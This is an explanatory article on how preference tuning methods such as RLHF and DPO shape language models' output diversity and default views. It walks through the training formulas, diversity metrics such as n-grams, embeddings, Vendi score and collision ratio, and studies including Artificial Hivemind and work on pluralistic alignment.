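# How preference tuning affects the diversity and cultural defaults of language models

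## Preference tuning, output diversity and defaults

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In preference tuning, developers then adjust the model towards answers that people, or other models, rate more highly. Tuned models are far easier to use, but they also tend to give more similar answers, both to one question asked many times and across different questions. Several studies also find that a tuned model's default, the view or style it adopts when the prompt specifies none, is closer to the views of some populations, often American or Western ones, than to those of others.

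### An illustration

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey in which people complete the sentence "The best way to reduce income inequality is" with one of four policies. In the survey, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% more education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. The table extends this example with invented counts of the answers that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a tuned model might produce in ten runs of the prompt.

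| Answer (illustration only) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | 5 | 10 |
| Education and job training | 2 | 0 |
| Universal basic income | 1 | 0 |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 1 | 0 |
| No answer, drifts into another exam question | 1 | 0 |

The last row is there because base models do not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The tuned model Tülu 3 405B gave Bush's name and the dates of both his terms, then stopped.

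Real models also produce the kind of repetition shown in the right-hand column. Slocum's team asked a preference-tuned model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member, and both samples they print feature a Dr. Amelia caring for her ailing father. Researchers call this mode collapse, in which the model concentrates its probability on one or a few of many acceptable answers.

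Tuning is often meant to concentrate a model's output on fewer answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Questions about income inequality differ because no evidence has settled them and reasonable people disagree. The training methods below do not distinguish between the two cases.

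### The training stages

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If a question in the training text is followed by a particular answer a fifth of the time, the best prediction gives that answer a probability of about a fifth. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that text prediction should therefore roughly preserve the mix of views among the people who wrote the text. They add that the match is loose, because clues in a prompt's wording can shift the prediction.

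All training after the base model is called post-training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern that later recipes extend. They started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate example answers, using about 13,000 prompts. SFT still trains the model to predict text, but the text now consists of questions followed by good answers.

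For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise preferences, and ranking nine gives 36. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Over 96% of the prompts were in English, and Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

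#### The reward model

Forty people cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so a reward model stands in for them. It is a language model with a changed final layer, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Developers fit the scores to the recorded pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

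$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\Delta$ is the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ with $e \approx 2.718$, maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. A 55 to 45 split among raters corresponds to a lead of 0.2. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

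Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each answer gets one score, regardless of who the rater was.

#### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT:

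$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ when the prompt is $x$. The dot in $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for all answers at once. The reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $D$ is the collection of training prompts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The score is averaged over prompts from $D$ and the answers the model generates to them, and the penalty is averaged over the prompts. The operator $\max_{\pi}$ means finding the model that makes the whole expression as large as possible.

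$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, averaged over the answers that $\pi$ produces, and it is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the reference model completes the inequality sentence with the minimum wage half of the time and the tuned model always does. If each proposed policy has only one wording, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

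The weight β determines how heavily that divergence is penalised. In the example, the penalty is 0.07 points of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation. Slocum and colleagues give the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a safeguard twice over: it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains diversity. Slocum's team blames the same term for the loss of diversity. Both accounts start from the same solution to the objective:

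$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Under the best possible model, $\pi^{*}$, the probability of each answer is the reference model's probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Because the scores are in an exponent and $\beta$ is small, modest differences in score can become large differences in probability.

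#### DPO, a shortcut

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation above to express the score in terms of the model: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^{*}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so that quantity cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, for each recorded pair:

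$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to that of the rejected answer $y_l$, with each probability measured against the reference model's. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert points out that this can happen in practice, and that the freed probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the preference data. How much this matters is still unclear.

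DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, and developers have used it to train many openly released models. It usually trains the model on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas RLHF keeps generating and scoring new answers as the model changes.

#### Checkable tasks

Since late 2024, developers have put growing effort into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. Raters' preferences do not affect the reward, and every correct solution earns the same amount, so the reward does not favour familiar wording over unusual wording. It also does nothing to preserve unusual wording.

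Lambert reports that many developers drop the KL penalty when training on tasks with checkable answers, since a correctness check is harder to exploit than a reward model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with both this method and RLHF. Its developers had found that running RLHF after the checkable tasks slightly weakened the model's reasoning, so they mixed the two kinds of prompt in every batch and applied a KL penalty of 0.1 only to the RLHF prompts.

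Such mixtures are now normal. According to Lambert, post-training recipes in 2026 run through many rounds, and some train separate specialist models before merging their skills into one. This complicates the evidence on diversity, because comparing a base model with the finished chatbot measures the combined effect of all post-training, not just preference tuning.

### Sampling and temperature

A model's probabilities become text through sampling. At each step the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ, and how often they do depends on a setting called temperature, written $T$. The software raises each token's probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales so that the results add up to one:

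$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token and every run gives the same answer. A count of different answers can therefore be interpreted only if the temperature is known. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. This let them measure both per-prompt diversity, the variety among answers to one prompt, and across-prompt diversity, the variety among answers to different prompts.

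Raising the temperature only partly undoes mode collapse. It helps when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test, but the gain can be small. With two options, one with a probability of 1% rises only to about 4% at a temperature of 1.4. In longer text, a higher temperature boosts unlikely tokens everywhere, including places where only one token makes sense. When Slocum's team reran the doctor story at 1.4, one of the two printed samples had a new name for the doctor and a new plot, while the other broke down into non-words and fragments of code.

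### Spread, centre and steerability

Discussions of "bias" or "homogeneity" in language models often treat three questions as one: how much a model's answers vary, where they are centred, and whether a user can still get other answers by asking. The income question shows how these differ. The table lists ten answers from each of four imaginary models, next to the imaginary survey.

| | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes |
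|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| "Always wage" model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Always taxes" model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "Mostly wage" model | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Even" model | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The "always taxes" model gives only one answer, and it is the least popular one. The "mostly wage" model usually gives the majority answer but produces all four in nearly the same proportions as the survey. Counting distinct answers would not distinguish "always wage" from "always taxes", and checking each model's most common answer would not distinguish "always wage" from "mostly wage".

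Averages can also mislead. On a five-point agreement scale, a model that gives five 1s and five 5s has the same mean as one that gives ten 3s. Sorensen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole distributions of answers.

A majority-culture default is the one closest to the views or style of the dominant group, either in the training data or in the society concerned. Those two groups may differ, so the term "majority" is clear only when the population is specified. In a country where most people favour tax cuts, the "always taxes" model would match the majority view.

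None of these counts answers the third question, which is about steerability, the ability to express a stated perspective faithfully when asked. Two models might both answer "minimum wage" ten times out of ten but respond differently when asked to make the case for lower taxes. One writes an argument that a supporter would recognise as their own, while the other produces a caricature or returns to the minimum wage. Only the first has kept its steerability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) make the same distinction between steerability and default behaviour in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, and note that neither implies the other. They give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default, which does little harm if the assistant switches as soon as it learns that the user is vegan.

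Defaults still matter even when a model can be steered, because many people never specify a perspective. Someone who asks once sees one answer and cannot tell how narrow the model's range of answers is. That narrowness is visible only across many users, who may all receive the same view.

### Three kinds of pluralism

If ten identical answers to a contested question are a problem, a better model could pursue any of the three aims that Sorensen and colleagues define.

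**Distributional pluralism** requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. The "mostly wage" model comes close. Matching a population is the natural aim when researchers use a model to simulate survey respondents. But someone has to choose the population, the model will express harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and for many open-ended questions no data exist on what people would answer. It may be the wrong aim for customer support, where an operator wants predictable behaviour.

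**Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable views in a single answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen's team counts a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A response to the income question would then set out all four policies. Deciding which views to include is difficult, because a careless choice gives weak positions equal standing with strong ones.

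Preference tuning might encourage models to present several perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a suggestion that ordinary tuning is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long conversational answers already tend to mention several perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues are less sure, since people also tend to prefer assertive answers.

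**Steerable pluralism** requires a model to reflect a perspective faithfully when asked, whether that of a culture, a school of thought or a value. Developers still have to decide which perspectives to allow, and steering a model with a label as broad as a nationality can produce stereotypes.

A single model may be unable to meet all three aims. An Overton-pluralist model could answer the income question ten times with almost the same balanced overview. It would then score very low on per-prompt diversity, even though each answer included every reasonable view. A distributionally pluralist model would score much higher, but each user would see only one policy, and one user in ten would see only the case for lower taxes. The choice of aim also determines what counts as evidence. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* places opinion-survey benchmarks under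 distributional pluralism, and both personalisation and adaptation to particular cultures under steerable pluralism. A model could do badly on the surveys and still adapt well to a culture the user names.

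## How output diversity is measured

A diversity measure turns a set of answers into one number. The set can come from a single prompt or from many, and Kirk and colleagues define a score for each case:

$$\text{PerPrompt}_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i) \qquad\qquad \text{AcrossPrompt}_D = D\big(\{y_{1},\, y_{2},\, \dots,\, y_{N}\}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the researcher's chosen diversity measure, $N$ is the number of prompts, $O_i$ is the set of answers to prompt $i$, and $y_i$ is the first answer in that set. Per-prompt diversity is the average of $D(O_i)$ over the $N$ prompts. Across-prompt diversity is $D$ applied to the set of first answers, one from each prompt. A model that puts Dr. Amelia in every doctor story has low per-prompt diversity. If it also opens its answers to every prompt with the same cheerful phrase, its across-prompt diversity falls too.

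### Four common measures

#### Distinct n-grams

The simplest measure divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. The answers "time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain eight words in total, five of them distinct, which gives 0.63 for single words. They contain six two-word runs, four of them distinct, which gives 0.67.

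This ratio falls as texts get longer, because words recur. The expectation-adjusted version (EAD) instead divides the number of different n-grams by the number that random drawing would produce:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

$C$ is the total number of n-grams in the answers and $V$ is the number of possible n-grams. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 100 random draws give about 99.5 different words, while 10,000 draws give about 6,300. Without the correction, the longer text would look over a third less diverse, although the same random process produced both. Kirk and colleagues average the score over n-grams of one to five words.

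#### Embedding distance

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two answers' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers average this similarity over every pair of answers (16 answers make 120 pairs) and subtract the result from 1, so an average similarity of 0.8 gives a diversity of 0.2. Unlike an n-gram count, this measure can treat a paraphrase as a repetition.

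#### Contradiction and entailment

Researchers can measure diversity by running a natural language inference (NLI) model on pairs of sentences from different answers. The model classifies whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Both job training and a higher minimum wage would reduce inequality" entails "A higher minimum wage would reduce inequality". Contradictions raise the diversity score and entailments lower it.

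#### The Vendi score

Ecologists often describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which is lower than the actual number if a few species dominate. Friedman and Dieng adapted this idea to machine learning in *The Vendi Score* (2022). For $n$ answers, the calculation has three steps:

1. Fill an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair of answers, from 0 to 1. Each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself.
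2. Divide the table by $n$ and find its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$. These add up to 1, and each is the share of the table that one independent pattern accounts for.
3. Take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes, the result runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. Two answers are enough to show why. If they are identical, then

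$$\frac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{Vendi} = e^{0} = 1$$

If they are unrelated, then

$$\frac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = (0.5,\,0.5), \qquad \text{Vendi} = e^{\log 2} = 2$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. A similarity of 0.7 gives eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, and a score of about 1.5 effective answers.

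The score can also be computed for the imaginary models that answered the income question. If two answers have a similarity of 1 when they name the same policy and 0 otherwise, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares of answers naming each policy. The "always wage" model scores 1, the "mostly wage" model 3.0 and the "even" model 3.9. The survey scores 3.2, so the model with the highest score is not the closest to the population.

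### Why the measures disagree

Two answers can make the same point in different words, and adding a single word can reverse a claim. The table shows how three of the measures would probably rate some pairs of short answers.

| Pair of answers (illustration) | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | NLI diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raise the minimum wage." / "Lift the legal pay floor." | High | Low | Low |
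| "Raise the minimum wage." / "Never raise the minimum wage." | Low | Low | High |
| "Raise the minimum wage." / "Fund job training." | High | Medium | Medium |

These metrics also disagree on real model outputs. Kirk and colleagues compared summaries from an RLHF model and its SFT predecessor. The RLHF model had much lower per-prompt diversity on n-gram and embedding metrics, but the NLI metric showed no meaningful difference. The study did not include a base model in this comparison.

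Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a larger split. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for metaphors on 12 topics, then repeated the request with an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective rank of the pooled answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 44 to 120. The team also had a language model sort the answers by their central idea. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Among answers the model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of all answers it could not classify roughly doubled, which makes the count of ideas hard to trust. Much of the rise in effective rank may have come from changes in vocabulary and sentence structure.

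### Length, temperature and the choice of embedding

Preference-tuned models tend to write longer answers, and most diversity measures change with length. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity when they tested models on general instructions rather than summarization. They suspect the measures, designed for texts of about a sentence, did not work on the much longer answers. Finding no difference in long answers is therefore weak evidence that preference tuning preserves diversity.

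Temperature matters at least as much. Some studies use a temperature of 0.5 and others use 1, sometimes with top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so their scores are not comparable. Comparing two models at the same temperature only partly solves the problem, because a temperature that keeps a tuned model coherent may make a base model produce nonsense, which most measures count as diversity.

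Embedding scores also depend on the embedding model, so a similarity of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which some embedding models gave high similarities even to random pairs of words, and a few dimensions of the vectors dominated the result. Nobody has yet calibrated a similarity threshold against human judgements on open-ended prompts like those chatbot users write. Schaeffer's team repeated their analysis with a second embedding model, which is a useful check, although two models may share the same fault.

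### Counting only answers of adequate quality

A model that makes mistakes often makes different ones each time. If ten attempts at a sum give ten wrong numbers, training that corrects them all will reduce diversity to its minimum without removing anything useful. Similarly, in open-ended tasks, a base model can produce more diverse output because it drifts off the subject or stops making sense, and training that corrects this also reduces diversity.

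In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted differences only among answers of adequate quality. They adapted 108 programming competition problems by removing each problem's goal but keeping its input format. A model could write any program that accepted that input, and it wrote 32 for each prompt. The researchers ran every program on test inputs. A program was valid if it produced an output each time without an error, and two valid programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. Renaming variables therefore did not raise the score, and the method did not need a language model as a judge.

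The simplest version of their score is a fraction:

$$\text{Div}(P) = \frac{\text{number of different behaviours among valid programs in } P}{\text{number of programs in } P}$$

If 8 of a base model's 32 programs run and all 8 behave differently, its score is 8/32, or 0.25. If nearly all of a tuned model's 32 programs run but show only 14 different behaviours, its score is 14/32, or 0.44. The tuned model scores higher because it produces more distinct working programs, even though it also produces more duplicates.

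The main comparisons use the share of program pairs that differ. A higher score does not always mean more distinct working programs, because a working program paired with a failed one counts as a difference, while a pair of failed programs does not. For example, 32 copies of one working program would score 0, but replacing 16 of them with failed programs would raise the score to 0.52.

For stories, the team used 100 creative-writing prompts. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and how similar pairs of stories were. The difference between two stories counted for less if either was poor.

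The models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and included untuned base models. Most had either 7 to 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. The table gives the results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A positive value means the preference-tuned models scored higher, and values above 0.8 or below -0.8 are conventionally considered large.

| Preference-tuned models compared with | Code, quality ignored | Code, quality counted | Stories, quality ignored | Stories, quality counted |
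|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | −2.29 | +1.29 | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| SFT models | −1.86 | +0.77 | −2.39 | +1.54 |

Taking quality into account reversed the result for both code and stories. The figures that ignore quality use embedding distance for code and the judge's similarity ratings for stories. In code, the advantage over SFT came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning. Models trained only as far as DPO scored slightly higher than SFT models, but the difference could have been due to chance.

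Shypula and colleagues also compared only the valid programs, and found more duplicates among those from the preference-tuned models than among those from the SFT models. The preference-tuned models had gained on the combined score because many more of their programs ran. The combined score is useful to a developer who wants many varied test programs, but the comparison among valid answers is more relevant to whether tuned models express fewer views. Opinions can't be tested by running them, so filtering them for quality would require a judge, whose own preferences could remove unusual views along with bad ones.

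### Variation within and between simulated people

Social scientists have begun to use language models in place of survey respondents, which requires simulated people who differ from one another but are each consistent. A single round of questions cannot test for this. It gives the same result for a group in which half the people firmly associate a word with red and half with blue as for a group in which everyone picks red or blue at random each time. Asking everyone twice distinguishes the groups, because members of the first repeat their answers, while members of the second contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other.

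Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, simulated 150 people per model and asked each one twice which colour they most associated with each of 199 words. They compared the distance between one simulated person's two colours with the distance between different people's colours. A larger gap between these distances indicates that the simulated people have more distinct individual associations. Real participants in an earlier study scored 15.82, and no model reached that level.

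A second task used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of a word. For human participants, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for American politicians. Most models scored well below these figures, and their scores were not consistently higher for politicians. Yet pairs of simulated people agreed no more often than pairs of real people did. The disagreement among simulated people was mostly noise rather than distinct points of view, which a simple count of different answers would not have shown.

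Murthy and colleagues tried to create more varied populations by raising the temperature and by giving each simulated person a persona with a race, gender, age, home town and job. They also tried putting an unrelated Wikipedia sentence before the question, either intact or with its words shuffled. Changing the prompt helped more than raising the temperature. The irrelevant text increased variety more than the personas did, which suggests that the gain from changing the prompt was also largely noise.

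On average, preference-tuned models scored lower than their counterparts in both tasks, though the Gemma family was a partial exception. The study does not show the effect of tuning as a whole, because the researchers dropped the only base model, Llama 2, from both tasks after it gave too many invalid answers. Most of the remaining pairs compare two models fine-tuned from the same base model, one with preference tuning and one without. All these pairs used AI-generated rather than human preferences, and all the models had 7 billion parameters.

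### Similarity within and between models

Trying a second chatbot after a dull answer helps only if the second one answers differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models give different answers, using 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25.

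Individual models often gave similar answers to the same request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model gave the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, used some identical phrases to describe an iPhone case.

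These figures should be compared with how similar good answers to the same prompt would be anyway. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but that is a very low baseline, since any two answers to the same prompt share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 of the Hivemind models and looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team identified ideas. Among all same-prompt pairs in the original study, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. Answering the same prompt therefore explains some of the apparent homogeneity, but not all of it.

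Schaeffer's team also challenged the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and described two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer's team reanalyzed 2,150 answers from the original project and found that 90% used the river metaphor and only 3% used weaving. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the two groups more cautiously, as regions visible in a plot, and says that the unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline.

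The river result shows strong concentration, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same prompt, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's or reflect how people answer. Such answers are hard to obtain. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

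Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automated scores match human opinion when several answers are equally good. They collected 25 independent human judgements on each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers, then compared them with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. The automated scores matched average human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. A reward model that gives different scores to two answers people like equally would push training towards one of them.

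Part of this drop is a statistical effect. When answers barely differ in average rating, small random errors make up most of the remaining variation, so any scorer's correlation with the average will fall. The result shows that reward models are unreliable at ranking answers with similar average ratings, but not that they consistently prefer conventional answers.

The Hivemind study does not compare tuned models with untuned base models, which the researchers leave to future work. They say they cannot tell whether the similarity comes from the original training text, from tuning, or from training models on each other's output. Their findings describe what users of current chatbots see but are not evidence that preference tuning caused the similarity.

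### Many views in one answer

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time, and 132 of the answers listed several. Counting every metaphor on those lists gave an effective number of 6.2 metaphors, compared with 1.9 among answers that gave only one. The same model can look varied or repetitive depending on whether researchers count answers or the ideas inside them.

Building on this point, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) object more broadly in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that a tuned model's long answer often contains what a base model would spread over several short ones. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, distributional pluralism falls while Overton pluralism rises. They compared the untuned Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, both in their 7-billion-parameter versions, and drew five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.5. They used one set of 434 disputed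 yes-or-no questions and another of 50 open-ended requests for information or advice.

On the disputed questions, the chat model's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's. The average overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both and did so consistently. On the open-ended requests, the researchers found some content in the base model's answers that was missing from the chat model's, but mostly in answers that GPT-4 had rated unhelpful.

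Longer answers on one topic will share more words, so length could explain some of the rise in overlap, but not all of it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and had an even higher overlap, 0.45. Some of the rise seems to come from better behaviour rather than lost ideas. On the open-ended requests, adding a few example conversations to the base model's prompt, without further training, raised its average helpfulness rating from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5. It also raised its overlap from 0.11 to 0.24, more than halfway to the chat model's 0.34.

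The objection is strong for questions where a survey of views is a good answer, but it does not apply to requests for a single story, name or slogan. Lake and colleagues also tested only small models in English and relied on GPT-4 to judge what was missing. They warn that their results do not show that tuned models handle diverse views well in high-stakes settings.

### Models more varied than people

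More diversity is an improvement only up to a point. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure a model against a chosen human target using collisions. The collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. For answers with probabilities $p_a$ it is

$$C(p) = \sum_a p_a^2$$

The collision ratio, $R$, is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the human target, a higher ratio means its outputs repeat too often, and a lower ratio means they are too varied (over-dispersed). The table gives $R$ for the income survey.

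| | Collision probability | Collision ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.375 | 1 |
| "Always wage" model | 1 | 2.7 |
| "Always taxes" model | 1 | 2.7 |
| "Mostly wage" model | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| "Even" model | 0.26 | 0.7 |

The "even" model is over-dispersed because it gives unpopular policies too often. Like a count of distinct answers, $R$ is the same for the "always wage" and "always taxes" models.

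The researchers tested four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families on questions from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer. For three of the models, the median ratio of human variety to model variety was between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers had roughly a third to two thirds of the variety of human answers. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a ratio close to 1. A separate test used programming problems and compared the structure of the models' programs with that of human solutions. Both Gemma models' programs were less varied than the human solutions, and both Qwen models' programs were more varied. The four ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

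These results are evidence against the claim that language models are always less diverse than people. The programming result is harder to interpret because the human solutions had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Some of the models' extra variety may therefore come from incorrect programs.

Skobelev and colleagues call their starting models "base" models, but all four had already been instruction-tuned. Without an untuned comparison, the study cannot show whether preference tuning raised or lowered the ratios. Further SFT on human answers can correct them, however. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. With fewer examples, a ratio could move further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started near 1 but rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

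## Which training stages reduce diversity

Researchers need copies of the same model saved after each stage of post-training to find out which stages reduce diversity. The first widely read account of mode collapse in language models instead compared two commercial models whose training OpenAI had not fully described, and attributed the collapse to a method that OpenAI had not used on either model.

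### An early misattribution

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the tuned model replied in almost the same words every time that there was no one answer. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while the tuned model had a much sharper peak at 97. When janus rewrote parts of an answer and let the model continue, the text often returned to the same closing sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

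In the original title, janus attributed text-davinci-002's odd behaviour to RLHF, but later added a correction because several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not train the model that way. janus had discussed the behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. OpenAI's documentation then described the method as SFT on human-written examples and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Human ratings therefore influenced the model only by determining which answers it imitated.

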